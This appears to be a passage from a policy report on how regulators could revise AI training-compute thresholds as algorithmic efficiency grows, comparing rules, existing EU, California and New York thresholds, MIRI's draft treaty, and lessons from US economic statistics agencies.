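Powell compared setting interest rates during the 2025 shutdown to driving in fog. MIRI uses the same comparison but adds a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. A central bank can reasonably slow down by leaving its rate unchanged for six weeks, but a regulator does not slow down at all by leaving a compute threshold unchanged.

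Robust control, which plans for the worst case, is harder to use here because the worst case depends on which studies the regulator believes. Across the studies that Epoch AI collected, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Planning for 300× gives a threshold of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's average of 60× a year gives 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 90th percentile. A few individual comparisons have produced rates of 30,000× or more, so a single unusual pair of models could determine the policy, whereas a percentile is less sensitive to such outliers.

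Uncertainty about whether a problem will grow on its own is a better argument for cutting the threshold further. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could cause rapid algorithmic progress just by running. If so, a threshold that is too loose this year could speed up efficiency growth next year, much as uncontrolled inflation can feed further inflation.

### Fixed yearly cuts and recalculated levels

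A difference rule for the threshold would use only the latest change in efficiency:

new threshold = old threshold / estimated efficiency gain over the past year

The regulator can start from a threshold that seems safe, without knowing how far away the dangerous level is. MIRI, for example, recommends keeping capabilities below those of today's leading models. Constant errors in the measured level also cancel out, as they do in the monetary version of the rule.

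Errors in the estimated yearly gain accumulate. The simplest difference rule cuts the threshold by a fixed factor each year, and the table shows the effect of a 3× yearly cut when efficiency actually grows 10× a year.

| Years since the base date | Threshold that keeps effective compute constant (FLOP) | Threshold after yearly 3× cuts (FLOP) | Effective compute it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
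| 2 | 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 10²¹ | 3.7 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

After three years, the largest permitted run has 37 times the intended effective compute. Suppose instead that the regulator learns the true growth rate after two years and cuts the threshold by 10× each year from then on. The threshold for the third year is 1.1 × 10²², and permitted effective compute stops growing. But it stays at 11 times the intended level, because the later cuts don't make up for the cuts in the first two years being too small.

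A rule recalculated from the revised level does make up for them. It divides the original 10²⁴ by the best current estimate of the whole gain since the base date, which gives 10²¹ in the third year. The drawback is a sudden cut from 1.1 × 10²³ to 10²¹, a factor of 111. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty that also has a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new cap would equal the amount of compute at which that treaty only begins to regulate. A regulator could spread the cut over several steps, but each step would leave a known excess in place for longer, which is hard to justify if being too loose is the worse error.

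Ordinary revisions have smaller effects. In the 2024 study of language models, the preferred estimate rose from 2.7× to 3.9× a year between the two versions. That revision would have lowered the threshold for two years after the base date from 1.4 × 10²³ to 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

Recalculation works best when researchers measure the whole gain directly, by comparing a new model with one from the base date. If each comparison has an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the base-10 log scale, the typical error is the same after three years as after one. Summing three yearly estimates with independent errors of that size gives a standard deviation of 0.69. At the 90th percentile, the required margin is 3.3× for the direct comparison and 7.7× for the sum.

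Redefining efficiency can also change its measured level without any change in what developers can do. The regulator would then have to restate the permitted effective compute under the new definition, just as economists recalculate old GDP figures when the definition of output changes.

Tests of new models offer another check on the level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold, but not as the threshold itself, because tests cannot cover every risk. Suppose several models trained at the cap score on average 0.20 units above the intended capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues. That gap is the difference between a 10× gain and a 3× gain, so the regulator would divide the threshold by 3.3. For a cap, this check comes late because the models have to exist before anyone can test them.

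A fixed annual cut can also make the threshold too strict if a treaty restricts research. Under MIRI's draft, monitored training runs may use only approved techniques, so efficiency in those runs should grow more slowly. If efficiency grew 1.5× a year while the threshold fell 10× a year, the threshold would be 44 times too low after two years. If the threshold were recalculated from data instead, the cuts would stop once the data showed the slowdown.

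### Forecasting to the end of a training run

A nowcast describes the present, but a threshold governs models that developers will finish later. Suppose the latest estimate is three months old when the regulator receives it, and the decision takes another three months. The threshold then applies for a year, matching the yearly review in Miotti's treaty. If a developer starts a four-month training run on the last day of that year, the model will be finished 22 months after the period the estimate describes.

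If *h* is this delay in years and *g* is the yearly growth of efficiency on the base-10 log scale, the formula becomes

threshold = permitted effective compute / (gain up to the latest estimate × 10^(gh))

Heim and Koessler recommend examining a threshold at least every couple of months. Reviewing it every two months shortens the delay in the example from 22 months to 12. The table gives the thresholds for a permitted effective compute of 10²⁴, using the date of the latest estimate as the base date.

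| Efficiency gain per year | Yearly review, 22 months ahead (FLOP) | Review every two months, 12 months ahead (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 1.5 × 10²² | 10²³ |
| 50× | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |

The more frequent review allows a threshold almost seven times as high at 10× a year, and 26 times as high at 50×. Deciding more often can therefore raise a cautious regulator's threshold more than the new indicator in the earlier example, which raised it 3.5-fold.

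The regulator could also publish a schedule that lowers the threshold every month, by about 17 percent if efficiency grows 10× a year. Developers with early runs would then not have to meet a limit meant for the last run of the year, and the small steps would give them less reason to rush a run before a deadline. The limit for each run should depend on its planned end date, because developers can adopt new methods during training and could otherwise start a long run early to get a looser limit. The schedule depends on a growth estimate, so the regulator should update it as soon as a new estimate is available.

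### When a revision points to a higher threshold

The formula gives a higher threshold if a new estimate shows that efficiency has grown more slowly than expected. It can also do so if the range narrows while the central estimate stays the same. A regulator who had already lowered the cap to 2 × 10²² FLOP when the new indicator arrived would have had to raise it to 7 × 10²² to benefit from the better data.

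A rule that only allows cuts would gradually make the threshold too low, because the regulator would always keep the lowest value any estimate had produced. Suppose eight independent estimates of the same gain each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.32 on the log scale. The largest of the eight errors averages 1.42 standard deviations above zero, so chance alone would make the threshold almost three times too low. The 90th percentile already includes a margin for such errors, and a ban on increases would add a second one.

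Irreversibility is a reason to wait before raising the threshold, but not to rule it out. Suppose a higher threshold brings a benefit of 1 for every half-year it is in force, but has a 5 percent chance of letting a developer train a dangerous model because the new estimate is wrong. Such a model would do harm of 100, so the expected harm is 5. If a study due in six months will show whether the estimate is right, waiting gives up a benefit of 1 and avoids that expected harm. If no further evidence is coming and the higher threshold would stay in force for ten years, the benefit is 20 and the regulator should raise it now. A regulator could therefore act on higher efficiency estimates at once and on lower ones only after a second, independent source confirms them.

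It should also check that the new figure measures the same quantity. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year for a fixed amount of data and a fixed model size. With this rate, the formula would give a threshold of 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, about six times the threshold based on 10×. But the estimate deliberately excludes gains from better data, which may account for most of the recent progress, so it does not show that 10× was too high.

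The threshold can also be raised for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Heim and Koessler mention better defences against misuse and evidence that models above the threshold pose little risk. In the formula, these raise the permitted effective compute. If society adapted fast enough to double that amount every year while efficiency grew 3× a year, the threshold would have to fall by only 1.5× a year.

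Heim and Koessler therefore regard efficiency growth as the upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. This limit holds only if other risks don't increase. They note that malicious actors could become more numerous or more capable, in which case the safe amount would shrink and the threshold would have to fall faster.

### Models trained under a threshold that was too loose

Lowering a threshold affects only future training. Suppose a developer follows the rules and trains a model with 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the regulator later finds that efficiency had grown 10× rather than 3×. The model has 3.3 times the effective compute the regulator meant to permit, but a new threshold of 10²³ FLOP would not apply to it because it has already been trained.

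MIRI's draft treaty faces a similar problem with models that predate it. It allows people to keep using them and to train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. Some, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, were trained with several times the compute the treaty would allow for new models. According to Heim and Koessler, post-training improvements can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If new methods improved gpt-oss-120b by that much again, it would match a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit on further training therefore has to fall as post-training methods improve, and for existing models it may matter more than the cap on new ones.

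If a model was trained under a mistaken threshold, the regulator could restrict its further training, monitor its use or order its deletion. Restricting further training is the easiest because inspectors already monitor large training runs, but the model would keep its current abilities. Monitoring its use would require inspecting much smaller clusters, and deletion is impossible to verify. Barnett considers it effectively impossible to stop people from running a model whose weights have been published if it is small enough for unmonitored clusters. Other developers could also train smaller models on the original model's output, which would make later training runs below the new cap more efficient.

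The regulator has more options before release. It could require developers to keep the weights of any model trained near the cap in monitored facilities until a later efficiency estimate covers the months in which they trained it. If that estimate showed the threshold had been too loose, inspectors could test the model while there were still few copies. The waiting period would also delay useful models, and it would not help if someone stole the weights during training.

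## Who produces the estimate and who may change the threshold

A regulator can recalculate a compute threshold only if someone publishes an efficiency estimate and someone has the legal power to act on it. If one body does both, it can skew the estimate to justify the threshold it wants. Governments have dealt with the same risk in economic statistics for decades, mostly through administrative rules about dates, labels and access to data.

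### How the United States publishes revisable figures

In the United States, BLS and BEA produce figures that the Federal Reserve uses to set interest rates. BLS is part of the Department of Labor, but the department does not direct its work, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. *Fiscal Year 2024 News* describes a federal regulation that requires other agencies to "enable, support, and facilitate" the work of the statistical agencies.

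The publication rules grew out of a dispute in 1971, when the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it characterised new unemployment figures, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The president's budget office responded with a directive, which it tightened in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* counts 36 statistics under these rules. They include GDP and the monthly employment figures. The main requirements are:

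- Agencies announce a year's release dates in advance and should publish monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the reference period.
- Agencies label each figure as preliminary or revised, and release routine revisions only on the regular dates.
- Agencies announce a change of method at least three reports before it takes effect.
- Every three years, agencies evaluate each series, including the size and direction of its revisions.

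Fixed release dates stop a government from holding back a bad figure until after an election. The directive also barred other executive branch officials from commenting on a figure for an hour after its release. The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) changed the length of that period.

A further rule requires the agency to improve its early estimates or publish later if preliminary and final figures differ by a lot compared with the usual change from one period to the next. AI efficiency estimates would probably fail this test. When Ho and colleagues revised their preferred estimate from 2.7× to 3.9× a year, the implied efficiency level after one year rose by a factor of 1.44, more than efficiency grows in a quarter at either rate. But publishing later would make the threshold depend on an even older estimate, so it makes more sense to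 publish on time with a wide interval.

Good statistics also need complete answers. US law requires businesses to answer the Census Bureau's economic census every five years, and lets the bureau use the answers only for statistics. BLS's monthly employer survey is voluntary in most states, but BLS corrects the results each year against tax records that employers must file.

The Federal Reserve has its own calendar of eight meetings a year and can meet in between. In March 2020 it cut its rate twice within two weeks at unscheduled meetings. It could do this without asking the statistical agencies to change their release dates.

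### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025, BLS reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Hours later, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reported. He claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* (2025) noted that the revisions were very large by historical standards, but that large revisions often happen when the economy is turning.

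BLS Commissioner McEntarfer could hardly have rigged the job estimates. According to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025), commissioners have no role in producing the estimates and see them only shortly before release. However, the law did little to protect her from being fired in her second year, because it sets a four-year term "unless sooner removed".

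The evidence on what happened to the figures is fairly reassuring. BLS's deputy commissioner took over, and later releases still showed weak job growth under the same president. The 911,000-job correction BLS announced that September is a weaker sign of independence, because most of the period it covered fell under the previous president. The White House withdrew its first nominee for commissioner after two months, and the American Statistical Association thinks the extensive press coverage probably contributed.

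Later commissioners know that a large revision can get them fired, which could make them reluctant to approve method changes that would produce one. McEntarfer called her dismissal an attack on an institution "arguably as important as the Federal Reserve for economic stability", according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Bureau of Labor Statistics Chief Recounts Shock of Getting Fired* (2025). The head of an agency that estimates AI efficiency would be at greater risk of dismissal, because revisions by a factor of 1.4 or more would be routine. A fixed term with removal only for stated misconduct would help, as would published code that lets outsiders reproduce the estimate.

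### Who can change existing and proposed thresholds

The AI thresholds now in law come with much less machinery. The table compares three of them with MIRI's draft treaty.

| Threshold | Who decides | On what evidence | How often | Fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Technological developments, such as better algorithms or hardware | "When necessary" | Up to six months after the Commission adopts a change |
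| California, 10²⁶ | The Legislature, on a department's advice | Technical developments, research, standards and stakeholders' views | Yearly advice from 2027 | A new statute |
| New York, 10²⁶ | The legislature, on an office's advice | Not specified | Yearly advice from 2028 | A new statute |
| MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ and 10²² | A technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Not specified | No schedule | At once, for 30 days |

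The EU's rule comes closest to a duty to update the threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission "shall" amend this number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers granted in the law. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate an individual model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This lets it deal with one unusually efficient model without changing the threshold for everyone.

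But the Commission judges when an update is necessary, and the article does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and better hardware, which is a reason to raise it because large runs become cheaper and more developers exceed it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold then reflected technology that was two and a half years old. Over that time, the effective compute of a 10²⁵ run would have grown about 16-fold if efficiency improved 3× a year, and over 300-fold if it improved 10× a year.

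California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under its review clause (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*), the state's Department of Technology should recommend definitions that developers can apply before training, that outsiders can verify, and that cover models "at the frontier". The last requirement points to a higher threshold as leading developers use more compute, even if efficiency gains make models below it more dangerous.

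California's legislators considered faster procedures. According to the California State Assembly, a committee's amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency update the definition of covered models from 2027. The governor vetoed that bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that early drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power over the definitions, but the final version leaves changes to the Legislature. SB 53 took almost nine months from proposal to enactment, according to the dates in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). If efficiency grows 10× a year, it grows about fivefold in that time.

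The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* writes the 10²⁶ threshold into the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. A new state office will recommend updates every year from 2028. The office can also issue regulations, for example to require more reporting, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But agencies normally cannot change a number that a statute fixes. Legislatures can act quickly if they already agree. The governor had already negotiated this amendment with lawmakers, and it took 80 days from introduction to signature.

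No government appears to have changed the number in any of these laws by early October 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but kept the 10²⁵ threshold. California's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, and the August copy of the state's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report. New York came closest when its amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a "large" developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

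### Emergency changes in the draft treaty

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the only one of the four proposals with an emergency procedure. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, gives its Director-General 60 days to evaluate a technical change and its council 90 days to examine it, according to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

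The 30-day limit favours the looser threshold. If the technical body cuts the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and one government objects, the cap returns to 10²⁴ a month later, even if the evidence for the cut is sound. The other government could still block every run above 10²³ FLOP, because any run above 10²² needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. It could not block runs below 10²², which need no approval.

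The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes with another version of the treaty. *Article III* of that version has the same 30-day emergency power, but its council has 15 countries and votes by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. This makes it harder for one country to block a cut, but the United States and China might not accept being outvoted on limits to their own AI industries.

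### A default formula with a power to override

How efficient training has become is a factual question, which a technical body can answer. How much effective compute to permit, and how much worse a loose threshold is than a tight one, are political choices. A political body should make those choices in advance and publish them. A formula can then calculate the threshold from the estimate and the political choices, in a procedure such as this:

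1. On four fixed dates a year, the technical body publishes its estimate of current efficiency, the interval around it and any revisions to earlier estimates.
2. Thirty days later, the threshold moves to the value the formula gives.
3. Before then, the political body may choose another value if it publishes its reasons. The override expires at the next quarterly change unless the political body renews it.
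4. In an emergency, the technical body may lower the threshold at once, and the cut stands until the political body votes it down.

The last rule reverses MIRI's default, so that a deadlock preserves the tighter threshold.

If the political body overrides the formula because it doubts the estimate, it should publish its own estimate. The technical body can later compare both with the revised figure, and after some years these comparisons would show whether the overrides had improved on the formula. Even an unjustified override does limited damage if it expires after three months. If efficiency improves 10× a year, leaving the threshold unchanged for three months increases the permitted effective compute by a factor of 1.8.

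US merger law requires companies to notify the government of acquisitions above a certain size. For two decades, the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted this threshold every year for growth in gross national product, so it has risen from the $50 million Congress set in 2000 to $126.4 million in 2025 without a new vote. But a 1 percent revision to gross national product would change the merger threshold by only about $1.3 million, while a revision to AI efficiency could change a compute threshold several-fold.

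The main alternatives are a fixed schedule of cuts written into law and full discretion for a regulator or legislature.

| | Fixed schedule | Full discretion | Formula with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cuts come on time but ignore new data | Fast or slow, as the decision-maker chooses | Quarterly, or at once in an emergency |
| Predictability | Exact for years ahead | Low | Known method, uncertain number |
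| Legal certainty | High | Low if the rules can change during a run | High if approval fixes a run's limit |
| Main target for lobbyists | The original law | Every decision | The technical body's methods, and overrides |

Officials with discretion can change a threshold quickly. President Biden set the first US reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations in an executive order of October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Developers had little certainty about a threshold that a president could remove with one signature. To provide legal certainty, the formula needs a rule for runs in progress. The authority could fix each run's limit when it approves the run, based on the planned end date, so that a later estimate would not make the run illegal.

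The formula's main weakness is that it makes the threshold hard to predict. When a new indicator arrives, a cautious threshold can rise 3.5-fold in one step, as in the earlier worked example, and developers cannot plan around such large changes. For a threshold that only triggers reporting, like California's, this unpredictability may outweigh the formula's benefits, and deciding each year whether to change the threshold could be enough. Relying on yearly decisions is riskier for a cap, because a year without a decision can permit ten times the intended effective compute.

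Full discretion also makes lobbying easier. A developer who wants a looser threshold only has to persuade the regulator to postpone a decision, because an unchanged threshold becomes looser as efficiency grows. Under the formula, the developer would need a public override every quarter. Lobbyists would then try to influence the technical body's methods, since a defensible choice of method can matter more than any override. In the capability data of Ho and colleagues, changing the estimated return to compute moves the estimated annual efficiency gain from 3.5× to 22×.

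In a forum discussion of the draft treaty's limits on research, the commenter Tsvi warned that a committee could face strong pressure to loosen restrictions, and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. The same could happen to a technical body that estimates efficiency. It should therefore follow the US rule of announcing changes in method three reports ahead, and publish the threshold under both the old and new methods.

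### Can developers' reports be trusted?

The technical body would depend on data from the companies it restricts. Only developers know their full training compute, internal test results and unpublished methods. They also all have an incentive to make efficiency growth look slow, because a lower estimate produces a higher threshold.

Business surveys mostly avoid this problem. Employers' answers are confidential, so they cannot lead to a tax bill, and with more than 100,000 employers, one answer hardly affects the national total. With AI, a handful of companies would supply most of the data. Suppose the technical body takes the geometric average of the gains that five developers report. If one of them reports half its true gain, the average falls by 13 percent. If all five do, the average halves and the threshold doubles. Confidentiality would not remove the incentive to underreport, because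 the companies would be trying to influence the published average.

The incentives are less uniform for compute. A developer near the cap wants to understate its compute to stay legal, but this makes its model look more efficient and lowers the next threshold for everyone. A developer far below the cap can safely overstate its compute. Understated test scores are a greater worry, because they make progress look slow and a model look harmless. Companies have an opposing incentive to advertise high scores for models they want to sell, but not for models they keep for internal use.

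Current laws require developers to report little of the necessary data. New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it does not list training compute among the details developers must publish about a new model. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The state office can share these summaries with other authorities, including the Attorney General, who enforces the law, so a company has more reason to be cautious about what it reports than it would on a census form.

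The two treaty drafts differ on who sees information about declared runs. Under Article IV of the book's version, the international agency keeps this information to itself unless it finds a violation, and Article X adds a general duty to protect commercial secrets. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the technical body shares the information with the United States and China. Sharing helps each government check on the other, but companies could fear that their methods would reach foreign competitors. A separate statistical unit could collect data on experiments under strict confidentiality, while inspectors rely on chip records and access to the models.

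Mandatory reporting would prevent developers from publishing only convenient results. In an invented example, five models have efficiency gains of 4×, 6×, 10×, 15× and 25×, with a geometric mean of 9.8×. If developers disclose only the two lowest, the mean is 4.9× and the threshold is twice as high as it should be. The technical body could encourage reporting by assuming a high gain for any model whose developer doesn't report.

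Auditors could then compare the reported compute with chip records and repeat the tests on saved copies of the models. Fines would have to be large enough to deter violations. RAISE allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs about $1 million. At the same price per FLOP, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $100 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be about 1 percent of that.

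Even honest reports can mislead if the rules for counting compute are incomplete. A joint post by Google DeepMind's policy newsletter and Epoch AI points out that the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, while Biden's executive order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that data took about a quarter of the main training budget. Neither approach captures all the compute behind reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An auditor can check whether a company followed the counting rules, but that does not fix gaps in the rules.

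The post also argues that updating thresholds would be enough only if all progress came from better algorithms in the main training phase. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent, probably with less than 10 percent more training compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think longer before answering, which doesn't count as training compute.

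Audits also cannot reveal a better method that a developer has not yet used. A developer could hold one back while the technical body prepares an estimate, then use it once the threshold is in force. The technical body could reduce its dependence on developers by running its own experiments. At MIRI's price, a 10²² FLOP run costs about $10,000, so twenty would cost about $200,000. Each would use about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. These runs could measure the gains from published methods at a more useful scale, but would still miss methods that developers keep secret.
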